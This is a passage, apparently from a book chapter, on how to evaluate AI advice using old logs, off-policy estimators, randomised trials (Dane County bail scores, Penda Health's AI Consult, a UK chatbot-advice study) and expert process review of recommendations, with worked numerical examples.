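This calculation also assumes *monotonicity*, meaning that Judge A would release everyone Judge B would. Suppose instead that Judge A releases 30 people whom Judge B would detain, and Judge B releases 10 whom Judge A would detain. Release raises the first 30 people's chance of a job by 10 points and lowers the other 10 people's chance by 10 points. Judge A's defendants then have 3 more jobs than Judge B's because Judge A releases the 30, and 1 more because Judge A detains the 10. The difference is still 4 jobs and 20 releases, so the calculation gives 20 points, even though release changes nobody's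 chance by more than 10.

Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, report that statistical tests frequently reject monotonicity, as does evidence from panels of judges who rule on the same cases. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how this assumption can fail when judges differ in what they value, what they expect beforehand, or how they read the evidence.

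Kolesár and colleagues suggest estimating a new policy's effect directly and accepting a range as the answer. If a court released everyone, Judge A's record shows that between 18 and 28 of every 100 defendants would fail to return, since only 10 outcomes are missing. This is Manski's method again, but the range is narrower because a lenient judge leaves fewer outcomes missing. For New York, they found that the range for releasing everyone was narrow enough to be useful, even without assuming monotonicity. It suggested that the additional people released would have higher rates of misconduct than those judges already release.

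Kolesár and colleagues then considered a quota that would make the strictest 90% of New York's judges release as many people as the most lenient 10% do. They could learn nothing from the record alone about the extra people released, because the stricter judges might meet the quota by releasing people whom no judge had released before. They could narrow the range only by assuming a limit on how often judges disagree, which they took from panels of judges in São Paulo.

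This matters because AI advice that encourages strict judges to release more people is more like a quota than like sending their cases to a lenient colleague. In Massachusetts, Kolesár and colleagues could estimate the effect of reassigning minor cases to the most lenient prosecutors, and the reassignment seemed to reduce crime. To conclude the same about a quota for the other prosecutors, they had to assume either implausibly high agreement between prosecutors or limits on how much the effect varies between defendants.

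### Scoring a new adviser on an old log

*Off-policy evaluation* is a more general way to use old records. A "policy" here is any rule that gives each option a probability in each kind of case. The method takes a log of what happened under an old policy and estimates how well a new one would have done. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes companies using it to screen content recommendation systems before trying them on live users.

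The simplest method is *inverse-probability weighting*. For each logged case, the overseer divides the new policy's probability of choosing the logged option by the old policy's probability of choosing it. This ratio is the case's weight. The estimate is the average of weight times outcome:

V = (1/n) × Σ [new probability ÷ old probability] × outcome

Suppose an old helpline sent people either to a clinic or home, partly at random. It sent mild cases home with probability 2/3 and severe cases to the clinic with probability 1/3. A new adviser would send every mild case home and every severe case to the clinic. The log has six cases, with 1 for a recovery within a week and 0 otherwise:

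| Case | Old helpline's choice | Old probability | New adviser's probability | Weight | Outcome | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | Home | 2/3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2, mild | Home | 2/3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, mild | Clinic | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, severe | Clinic | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5, severe | Home | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, severe | Home | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

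The last column adds up to 4.5, and 4.5/6 is 75%, compared with the 50% who recovered under the old helpline. Case 4 counts three times because the helpline sent only a third of severe cases to the clinic, so this patient also represents two who went home. On average the old probabilities cancel, as they did when an overseer scaled an adviser's scores by the chance of trying each option.

Six cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the patient in case 4 hadn't recovered, the estimate would have been 25% instead of 75%. Statisticians measure this fragility with the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 36/13.5, so the six cases are equivalent to only about 2.7 equally weighted ones.

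### When the log has no comparable cases

The method requires *overlap*, which means that every option being compared had some chance of being chosen in every kind of case. Suppose the old helpline had sent every severe case home. All three severe cases would then have a weight of zero, and the estimate would be 1.5/6, or 25%. This would in effect assume that no severe patient would have recovered at the clinic, although nobody knows how many would have. Even if the 50% recovery rate for mild cases were exactly right, the true figure could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

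Experienced decision-makers often break this condition because they agree with each other. If every doctor sends a certain kind of patient home, no log will record how those patients would have fared at the clinic. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the log contains everything the experts saw. They propose using the experts' consistency as information about the missing outcomes. This seems sensible when the experts agree because they are right, but if they share a mistake, an algorithm that learns from their agreement will repeat it.

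### When the decision-maker saw more than the log

Weighting can also go wrong when there is plenty of overlap. Suppose 200 patients have identical entries in the log, but the nurse who handled them could see that half looked pale. The nurse sent most of the pale patients to the clinic and most of the others home:

| | Sent to the clinic | Sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Looked pale | 48 of 80 recovered (60%) | 8 of 20 recovered (40%) |
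| Looked well | 18 of 20 recovered (90%) | 64 of 80 recovered (80%) |
| All, as in the log | 66 of 100 recovered (66%) | 72 of 100 recovered (72%) |

The clinic was better for both kinds of patient. If everyone had gone there, 75% would have recovered, compared with 60% if everyone had stayed home. But the log has no record of who looked pale, so weighting gives 66% for the clinic and 72% for home. An overseer using these estimates would conclude that a new adviser should keep people away from the clinic, and a log of two million patients would only make the overseer more confident. This is *hidden confounding*, in which something missing from the log affected both the choice and the outcome.

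*Doubly robust estimation* protects against some errors but not this one. It begins with a model that predicts the outcome of each option, then uses the weighted cases to correct the model's mistakes:

V = (1/n) × Σ [predicted outcome under the new policy + weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome of the logged option)]

In the six-case example, suppose the model predicts a 60% chance of recovery for mild cases sent home and 80% for severe cases sent to the clinic. The average prediction for the new adviser is 70%. The weighted errors add 5 points, which gives 75% again. The two methods agree here because the log contains each option in exactly the proportions the old helpline intended, but in most real logs they differ. With enough data and adequate overlap, the estimate is right if either the prediction model or the old probabilities are right, which is why the method is called doubly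 robust, but both are wrong when the log omits who looked pale.

An AI system that makes the decisions itself can avoid hidden confounding. If the log records everything the system received as input and the probability it gave each option, nothing else could have affected its choice. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* works out how to set those probabilities in advance so that the log will be as informative as possible about policies a company may want to test later. This is difficult because the company has to use the same probabilities to serve real users while it collects the log.

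### Logs of language-model advice

Hidden confounding also arises when people choose which AI system to ask. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of readers who like short summaries. They may pick a model known for brevity and rate it highly, so its average rating partly reflects who uses it. Programmers may turn to one coding assistant for their hardest problems, which makes it look worse than it is.

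Language models do have one advantage over judges. Nobody can ask a judge to decide a 2009 case again without remembering it, but a developer can give a new model the exact text that an old one received. Jin and Syrgkanis combine this kind of replay with a small experiment:

1. Run each candidate model on saved requests and keep its answers.
2. Assign models to a small number of users at random, and record how well the answers serve them.
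3. From this experiment, estimate how good a given answer to a given request tends to be.
4. Apply that estimate to the replayed answers and average the results for each model.

They prove that, under their assumptions, replay and the experiment are enough to compare the models fairly. The big log of ordinary use can only make the estimates more precise, and it doesn't always do that. In their tests on summarising and coding, no single way of using the log was best throughout.

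The assumptions exclude much of the advice people care about most. The model must affect the outcome only through its answer, the experiment must include answers of the kind the overseer wants to score, and each exchange must be a single request and reply. In a longer conversation, what the user types next depends on things the log doesn't contain. Replay could show what a newer model would have told Bethany Crystal about the red spots on her legs, but not what she would have typed in response or whether she would have gone to hospital.

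Weighting is also less reliable for sequences of decisions, because the weights multiply. Suppose a patient's treatment involves ten decisions, and at each one the old doctor had a 50% chance of doing what the new adviser would recommend. On average, only one patient in 1,024 would have received the new adviser's treatment from start to finish, so a log of 500 patients would probably contain none.

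*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tested AI advice on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using the records of 500 patients from a hospital database. It compared a doubly robust estimate with one that relied only on a model's predictions of outcomes. A language model that gave advice directly scored below the clinicians on both estimates. When a second model, trained on past outcomes, chose among treatments the language model proposed, the combination scored above the clinicians on both.

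That agreement is encouraging but weak evidence on its own. The doubly robust method gave a negative score to a policy of choosing treatments at random, while the other method gave it a positive one, so at least one of the methods can be badly wrong. The effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from what clinicians had done, so an adviser that always repeated their choices would be the easiest to evaluate, but it would be of little use.

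*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates AI agents, which carry out long tasks step by step, without using weights. It trains a model on old logs to simulate how an agent's surroundings respond, then runs the new agent in the simulation. Every run gives a complete result. But if the new agent does something that none of the old ones did, the simulated response is an extrapolation. This lack of overlap is harder to spot in a complete-looking result than in a weight that is zero or enormous.

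Regulators also rely on records like these. The European Union's AI Act requires appropriate accuracy from high-risk AI systems. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most. They can give a single answer if there is overlap and if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the missing outcomes are like the observed ones. Without those assumptions, they can still sometimes show that an algorithm should be replaced. For one common pair of measures of accuracy and fairness, they check whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would make the current algorithm one of the best available. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups of people concerned, and no less fair, whatever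 the missing outcomes are.

Once an AI system decides cases itself, its decisions determine what goes into the next record. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that receive an outcome only when their score for a case is high enough, and whose use may also change who applies or how people behave. For example, if a lender's model wrongly refuses all taxi drivers, none of them can show the mistake by repaying a loan, and the next version learns from a record with no taxi drivers in it.

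The lender can break this cycle by making some loans to learn from them. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) works out how much of this lending to do when each loan has a cost but improves later decisions. In the simplest case, where applicants all look alike, the best policy starts with a generous lending threshold and makes it stricter as results come in. Some of the early loans will lose money, but without them the lender couldn't find out whether its refusals were mistakes.

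## Randomised trials of AI advice

A lender who makes a few extra loans to learn from them is running an experiment. Overseers of AI advice can run one too, often at lower cost, by choosing at random who sees the advice. For example, they can randomise whether a judge sees a computer's recommendation before deciding whether to jail someone. Few people would accept jailing defendants at random, but in this experiment the judge still makes the decision and is free to ignore the recommendation.

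### The effect of having access

A trial of this kind compares people who had access to the advice with people who didn't, whatever either group then did. It estimates the average effect of access, which is the average difference between Y(D(1)), the result of deciding with the advice, and Y(D(0)), the result of deciding without it.

The measured effect of access to advice combines how often the advice changes a decision with how much the change helps. If advice changes 10% of decisions and each change raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, access raises the success rate by 2 points. Advice that changes 40% of decisions and raises the chance of success by 5 points each time has the same effect. A trial may find no effect because the advice was poor, because people ignored it or already planned to do what it recommended, or because its good and bad effects cancelled out. Whatever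 the result, the trial does not show whether a particular recommendation was right.

Comparing people who followed the advice with people who had access to it but didn't follow it has the same weakness as using ordinary records, because nobody randomised the choice to follow it.

### The bail trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant on a *signature bond*, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks that the defendant, if released, will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

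One judge took part in the trial and saw the score only in even-numbered cases, as Raji and Liu (2025) explain in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports interim results for 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the trial's cases.

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and 75% when the judge could. About a quarter of defendants got cash bail either way. The score therefore seems to have had a modest influence on who got cash bail and almost none on how many did.

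To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to account for two kinds of mistake: releasing a defendant who then commits a new crime, and imposing cash bail on one who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The court can see only the first kind. This is the selective labels problem again, so neither group's error rate is known, but the trial can still show the difference between the groups' rates.

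### How the unseen cases cancel

Here are invented results for two groups of 1,000 defendants:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a new crime | 180 | 160 |
| Released and behaved well | 570 | 580 |
| Got cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Let G be the number in each group who would behave well if released. Without the score, the judge released 570 of them, so the other G − 570 got cash bail needlessly. With the score, G − 580 did. Nobody knows G, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. Subtracting one number from the other therefore removes it:

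(G − 580) − (G − 570) = −10

Per 1,000 cases, the score prevented 10 needless decisions to set cash bail and 20 releases that would have ended in a new crime. That is 30 fewer mistakes, or a drop of 3 percentage points.

The two error rates remain uncertain. G is at least 580, because 580 people in one group behaved well after release, and at most 820, because 180 people in the other group didn't. The judge therefore made between 190 and 430 mistakes without the score and between 160 and 400 with it, but for any possible value of G, the judge made 30 fewer mistakes with the score.

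In general, let r be the share of all defendants who were released and committed a new crime, and w the share who were released and behaved well. Using 1 for the group with the score and 0 for the group without it, the change in the error rate is

(r₁ − r₀) − (w₁ − w₀)

Someone who thinks needless cash bail is half as bad as a release that leads to a crime can multiply the second bracket by one half. The method works for any such weight, and the researchers don't need to know what the judge noticed in the courtroom.

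It does require the score to affect defendants only through the judge's decision. If the judge told defendants that a computer had rated them dangerous, and some of them behaved better as a result, G would be larger in the group with the score and would no longer cancel. The score in one case must also not affect the judge's decision in another.

In the real trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found no significant change in the error rate, or in either kind of mistake, when the judge saw the score. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large improvement is unlikely.

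The same data can also test an algorithm deciding alone, although no court used one that way. When the score and the judge disagreed, the score was usually stricter. In the group where the judge did not see the score, the judge released 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and set cash bail for only 89 people for whom it recommended release. The court knows how the 195 behaved, but not how the 89 would have behaved if released. Because only those 89 outcomes are missing, the researchers could calculate a range for the difference between the score and the judge.

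Even with that uncertainty, following the score would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The data favoured the judge when needless cash bail was weighted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a crime. Below that weight the comparison was inconclusive, and the data did not favour the score at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. They also had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, decide the same cases from the same information, and it too set needless cash bail more often than the judge.

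### What counts as a correct decision

All of these comparisons define a correct decision by how the defendant would behave if released on a signature bond. If the defendant would commit a crime, cash bail counts as correct. But some defendants pay the bail and commit the crime anyway, so the judge gets credit for a decision that did not prevent the crime.

An earlier analysis of the trial separated defendants who would offend only if released from those who would offend either way. This distinction is closer to what a judge wants to know, but it requires stronger assumptions because it depends on both potential outcomes for the same person. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* drops the distinction to avoid those assumptions, and lists this as an important limitation. The definition also leaves out other things a judge may care about, such as whether a defendant would lose a job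 while in jail.

### When the trial changes the decision-maker

The Dane County judge saw the score in every other case. If a court adopted the score permanently, the judge would see it in every case and might use it differently. Judges often try to be consistent, so one who sees a score only half the time might get into the habit of deciding without it.

Raji and Liu show how this could bias the result. Suppose the share of defendants who get cash bail would rise by 10 percentage points if the judge always followed the score. Suppose also that when the judge and the score disagree, the judge follows the score 40% of the time if it is available in half of cases, and 60% of the time if it is available in all of them. The trial would then find an increase of 4 points, but using the score in every case would produce an increase of 6.

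The bias can also go the other way. A judge who gets too many high-risk warnings may start to ignore them. Permanent use would bring twice as many warnings as a trial that shows the score in half of cases, so the trial would overstate the score's effect. A judge may also see the score's mistakes and gradually stop trusting it.

The trial's researchers had tested whether the score in one case affected later decisions and found no significant sign that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test reorders the cases but always leaves half of them with a score, so it can't detect a habit that depends on that proportion. They suggest randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the score and others never do.

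Raji and Liu's objection seems logically right, but they have not shown that it made much difference in Dane County. They simulated other designs using the trial's data, and for one group of defendants the estimated effect changed as much as tenfold. Those simulations assume that judges respond to the score in the ways Raji and Liu describe, and that assumption needs testing. Randomising judges also has a drawback, because it requires more than one judge, while randomising cases allows a trial with a single judge to compare thousands of them.

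### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for less time than doctors, see most of the patients. In 2025 Penda tested a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

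Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Penda assigned the clinicians in randomised blocks, according to a 2026 abstract with the same title. Independent physicians reviewed the records for mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for about every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

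The patients' reports were less conclusive. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Several of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, so a more independent trial was worth doing.

During the study, the share of visits in the AI group that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid the problems before the tool flagged them. If Penda had switched the tool on and off between patients, clinicians would have carried those lessons into visits without it, and the comparison would have understated the tool's effect. Randomising clinicians avoids most of this problem.

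A second trial of AI Consult, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), also randomised clinicians. The researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it at 16 Penda clinics. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. OpenAI had helped Penda develop the tool but had no part in designing or analysing this trial.

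The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a hospital, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who didn't know each patient's group phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors decided which events counted as treatment failure.

The panel's doctors also rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing whether the clinician had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The doctors gave the AI group higher ratings for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness, with *odds ratios* of about 1.7. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. If half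 of the treatment plans in the ordinary group reached a given standard, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean that about 63% reached it in the AI group.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the ordinary group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group, but the adjusted estimate suggests that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%.

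### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but it probably came from differences between the clinics. They randomised clinicians, not patients, and each clinic had only six or seven clinicians on average, so by chance some clinics treated many more patients in one group than in the other. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the ordinary group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585.

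This matters if treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker. A simple example with invented numbers shows how the direction can change:

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 failed (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 failed (2.4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 failed (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 failed (0.8%) |
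| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 failed (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 failed (2.0%) |

The AI cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker patients. Adjusting for the clinic compares patients with others at the same clinic. Adjusting for the clinician also keeps a few busy clinicians with unusual results from dominating the comparison.

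The adjusted figure is the better one to use, but it isn't strong evidence that the AI helped. Its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but they aren't independent, because they came from a single model that pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall one.

Because so few treatments failed, small gaps in the data also matter. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the ordinary group. These 90 patients are fewer than 1% of the total, but nearly half as many as the recorded failures. If treatment had failed for all 61 in the AI group, which is very unlikely, that group's failure rate would have been 3.4% instead of 2.2%.

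### How many patients it would take

If treatment normally fails for 2.0% of patients, an odds ratio of 0.77 would bring that down to about 1.5%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an 80% chance of detecting this difference requires

n = 2.80² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985] / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 patients in each group

The trial had about 4,700 patients. It was designed to detect a much larger fall, from 2% to 1%, which requires about 2,300 patients in each group by the same formula.

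Both figures assume that patients' results are independent, but patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this with a *design effect* of 1.5, meaning that they needed 1.5 times as many patients. With about 90 patients per clinician, a correlation of only 0.006 between patients of the same clinician produces a design effect of that size. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would then take about 16,200 patients in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

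Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing outcomes, but only 14 occurred in the AI group and 17 in the ordinary group. Calculations after the first results suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take over 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

### Better ratings without clearly better outcomes

The panel's ratings improved a lot, but the patients' results may not have improved at all. Both findings could be accurate, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, told the University of Birmingham that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may therefore produce only small changes in outcomes.

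Suppose a poor treatment plan fails 3% of the time and a good one 1% of the time, and the AI raises the share of good plans from 50% to 63%. The failure rate then falls from 2.0% to 1.74%. Although a poor plan triples the risk of failure, a trial would need over 42,000 patients in each group to detect this fall, before allowing for clustering.

The notes may also have improved more than the care. The panel judged diagnoses and plans from clinicians' notes, and the tool mainly commented on those notes. It also let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record. A clinician who had always asked about allergies might now write the answer down, which would raise the rating without changing anything for the patient.

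The trial's other results provide some support for this. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, diagnosed high blood pressure, or referred malnourished children to a nutritionist. However, some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients and could have missed a real improvement. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the language model.

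Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was justified in 28% of cases. If the panel was right, the trial measured the effect of good advice that clinicians often did not fully follow, and a hospital that persuaded clinicians to follow it might see a larger benefit.

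There is strong evidence that notes improved and fairly good evidence that clinical judgement did, but it is still unclear whether patients benefited. An overseer would have expected clearly better outcomes after seeing only the ratings, but might have switched the tool off after seeing only the raw failure rates.

### Different effects on different people

An average can hide effects large enough to matter. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 for business advice, and the others received a standard business guide. On average, access to the assistant had no detectable effect on business performance. But owners whose businesses were already doing well did better with it, while those whose businesses were struggling did worse.

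If this pattern is real, it is useful, because an overseer can see how well a business is doing before offering it the assistant. A programme could offer the assistant to the stronger businesses and find another kind of help for the weaker ones. An overseer who saw only the average effect might have concluded that the assistant did no harm but was not worth the money.

Differences between subgroups are harder to establish than overall effects. If researchers divide the participants into two equal halves, the estimate for each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate. A trial that needs 640 people to detect an overall effect of a certain size would therefore need 2,560 to detect a difference of that size between the halves.

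Researchers can also divide the participants in many ways. If they try 20 independent comparisons where there is no real difference, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes the usual 5% test. This may have happened in the Penda trial, where clinicians with AI Consult classified significantly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50%, against 54% without it). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes. They could be right, but they compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so chance is also a reasonable explanation.

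Before acting on a subgroup finding, an overseer should check whether the researchers chose the subgroups before seeing the results, and preferably wait for a second trial. The Dane County researchers' best rule was to show the score only for defendants with high scores and a warning for violence. This cut the estimated error rate by only one percentage point.

### Personal advice in Britain

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of everyday chatbot advice run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The trial recruited 2,302 people who were representative of the UK population. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies and interests instead.

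Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it. Over 60% reported following even advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes. The researchers also gave the chatbot personal information about a random half of the advice-seekers, which raised the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Immediately after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower in the group that received advice than in the group that talked about hobbies, perhaps because people in the advice group had been thinking about their problems. Well-being did not differ between the groups at the follow-up.

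Without the control group, the researchers might have reached a more favourable conclusion, because people who followed the chatbot's personal advice improved more than people who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, where 59.5% said they had followed the suggestions they received, and those who did improved at least as much as the people who followed personal advice. People who are ready to make changes in their lives may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better a few weeks later.

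Without the hobby group as a control, the researchers might also have blamed the advice when people got worse. Roughly 6–8% of people in each group got noticeably worse on short questionnaires about depression and anxiety. The similar rates are good evidence against a large increase in harm, although the advice could still have hurt some people and helped a similar number of others.

Since both groups talked to a chatbot and received suggestions, the trial also can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted that answer. A filter removed potentially harmful messages before anyone saw them. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful before filtering, but the results may not apply to a system without a filter, or to someone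 in a crisis who talks to a chatbot for months.

### Short follow-up and superseded models

Two or three weeks is long enough to try a new bedtime but too short to find out whether changing careers was a good idea. The Penda trial followed patients for 14 days, so it could not have detected most of the benefit of finding high blood pressure early, because that benefit takes years to appear. It would also have missed slow harms. For example, clinicians who rely on an AI to catch their mistakes might gradually lose the ability to catch them alone. Red alerts fell in the 2025 study, which suggests that clinicians were instead learning from the tool, but the study didn't measure how they would perform after losing it.

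Longer trials are also more likely to report on outdated AI models, because developers replace models quickly. The British trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Penda chose GPT-4o for AI Consult before OpenAI released more capable models such as GPT-4.1 and o3. The results of Penda's second trial came out about a year after the last patient enrolled, and Agweyu and colleagues describe those results as a benchmark for that time rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

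Some of these trials' findings may still apply to newer models. A better model might give better advice, but clinicians could still ignore much of it, and most patients would still recover without it. In clinics where treatment fails for 2% of patients, even perfect advice could lower the failure rate by at most 2 percentage points. If a new model halved that rate, detecting the improvement would take a trial about as large as Penda's, and the developer might replace that model too before the results came out.

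## Expert review of the reasoning behind advice

*Process review* means judging advice by its information, reasoning and options rather than by its result. An overseer can review advice this way on the day an AI system gives it, whereas a trial can take longer than the period in which the model is used. Process review doesn't require a counterfactual outcome, and it works for one-off decisions that can't be tested in a trial. It requires a standard of good reasoning and reviewers who apply that standard consistently.

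### From an old complaint to a checklist

Baron and Hershey quote the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who complained in 1662 that people get blamed for bad luck even when they act as wisely as they can. In 1984 Ward Edwards, who called a decision a bet, described the difference between a good decision and a good outcome as "a very familiar elementary point".

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, helped build a profession around this point. According to INFORMS (2026), a society for operations researchers, he coined the name *decision analysis* for methods of engineering good decisions. Howard Raiffa, another of the field's founders, lists a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard in *Decision Analysis* as the first published paper to refer to it.

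Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, complain that people confuse decision analysis with one of its tools, the decision tree. They compare this to confusing surgery with the scalpel. They write that most of the effort in a real analysis goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the results. A reviewer who checks only an AI system's arithmetic therefore leaves most of the analysis unchecked.

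Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024), in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, divide a good decision into six elements. The frame is the problem to solve. Alternatives are what the decision-maker can do, information is what they know, and values are what they want. *The Requirements for Decision Quality* calls these three the "decision basis". Reasoning combines them into a choice, and commitment turns the choice into action. Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) has people rate each element from 0% to 100%, where 100% means further improvement would not be worth the resources it would take. The decision's overall rating is the lowest of the six.

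### The six elements applied to one recommendation

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) prints one exchange in full. A 25-year-old American wanted to "go out more and enjoy my life without sacrificing my savings" and asked where to put money as interest rates fell. The researchers replaced the figures in the request with those of a simulated 26-year-old who earns $68,810, has $24,380 saved and pays $1,700 a month in rent, then sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with an instruction to answer in at most 200 words.

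GPT-5.2 recommended keeping an emergency fund of three to six months' essential expenses, automatically investing perhaps 15–25% of gross pay, and putting $300–600 a month into a separate account for fun. It also recommended broad index funds for long-term money.

| Element | What a reviewer needs to see | What this exchange contains |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The problem the adviser tried to solve | Difficulty with spending, which is how the user described it |
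| Alternatives | Distinct options, with reasons for rejecting the losers | One overall plan, with ranges |
| Information | The facts used, and the relevant facts missing | Income, rent and savings, but nothing about debts or job security |
| Values | What the user wants and would give up for it | Enjoyment and safety, with the balance left to the user's comfort |
| Reasoning | The steps from the facts to the figures | No derivation of 15–25% or $300–600 |
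| Commitment | A realistic way to carry out the plan | Automatic transfers on payday |

A reviewer can check some of this immediately. The user takes home $62,223. Investing 25% of gross pay, paying the rent and putting $600 a month into the fun account would leave about $1,450 a month for everything else, so the plan is affordable even at the top of both ranges. That doesn't show it is the best plan, and a 200-word answer has little room to compare it with others.

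The missing information is a more serious fault because it could have changed the advice. If the user had credit-card debt at 20% interest, paying that off would probably be better than buying index funds. The weakest-link rule is too crude here, because a missing fact that couldn't have changed the choice does no harm, no matter how much it lowers the rating for information.

Decision analysts value a question by estimating how often the answer would change the choice, and how much the change would help. In the case of the user whom an AI told to treat a severe headache with aspirin at home, suppose that one further question would reveal an emergency in 1 of every 50 such users, and that going to hospital would cut the risk of death in those emergencies from 30% to 10%. Asking would then prevent 4 deaths per 1,000 users and take each user a few seconds. These numbers are invented, but with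 real ones a reviewer who didn't know what happened to any of the users could still fault the adviser for not asking.

Missing alternatives are harder to notice than missing facts. Spetzler and colleagues describe a Canadian oil company where engineers kept proposing a new extraction plant with its own refinery and the board kept rejecting it. When the board insisted on other options, the analysis favoured using the new extraction technology and paying another company to refine the oil. A reviewer could have checked every figure in the original proposal without discovering that option. The story comes from consultants who sell the method and doesn't cover what happened after the decision, so it illustrates the argument for considering alternatives but doesn't test it.

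### Keeping the result out of the review

Baron and Hershey sort information into what only the decision-maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both knew. A fair review needs the two to share as much information as possible, and two precautions help increase what they share.

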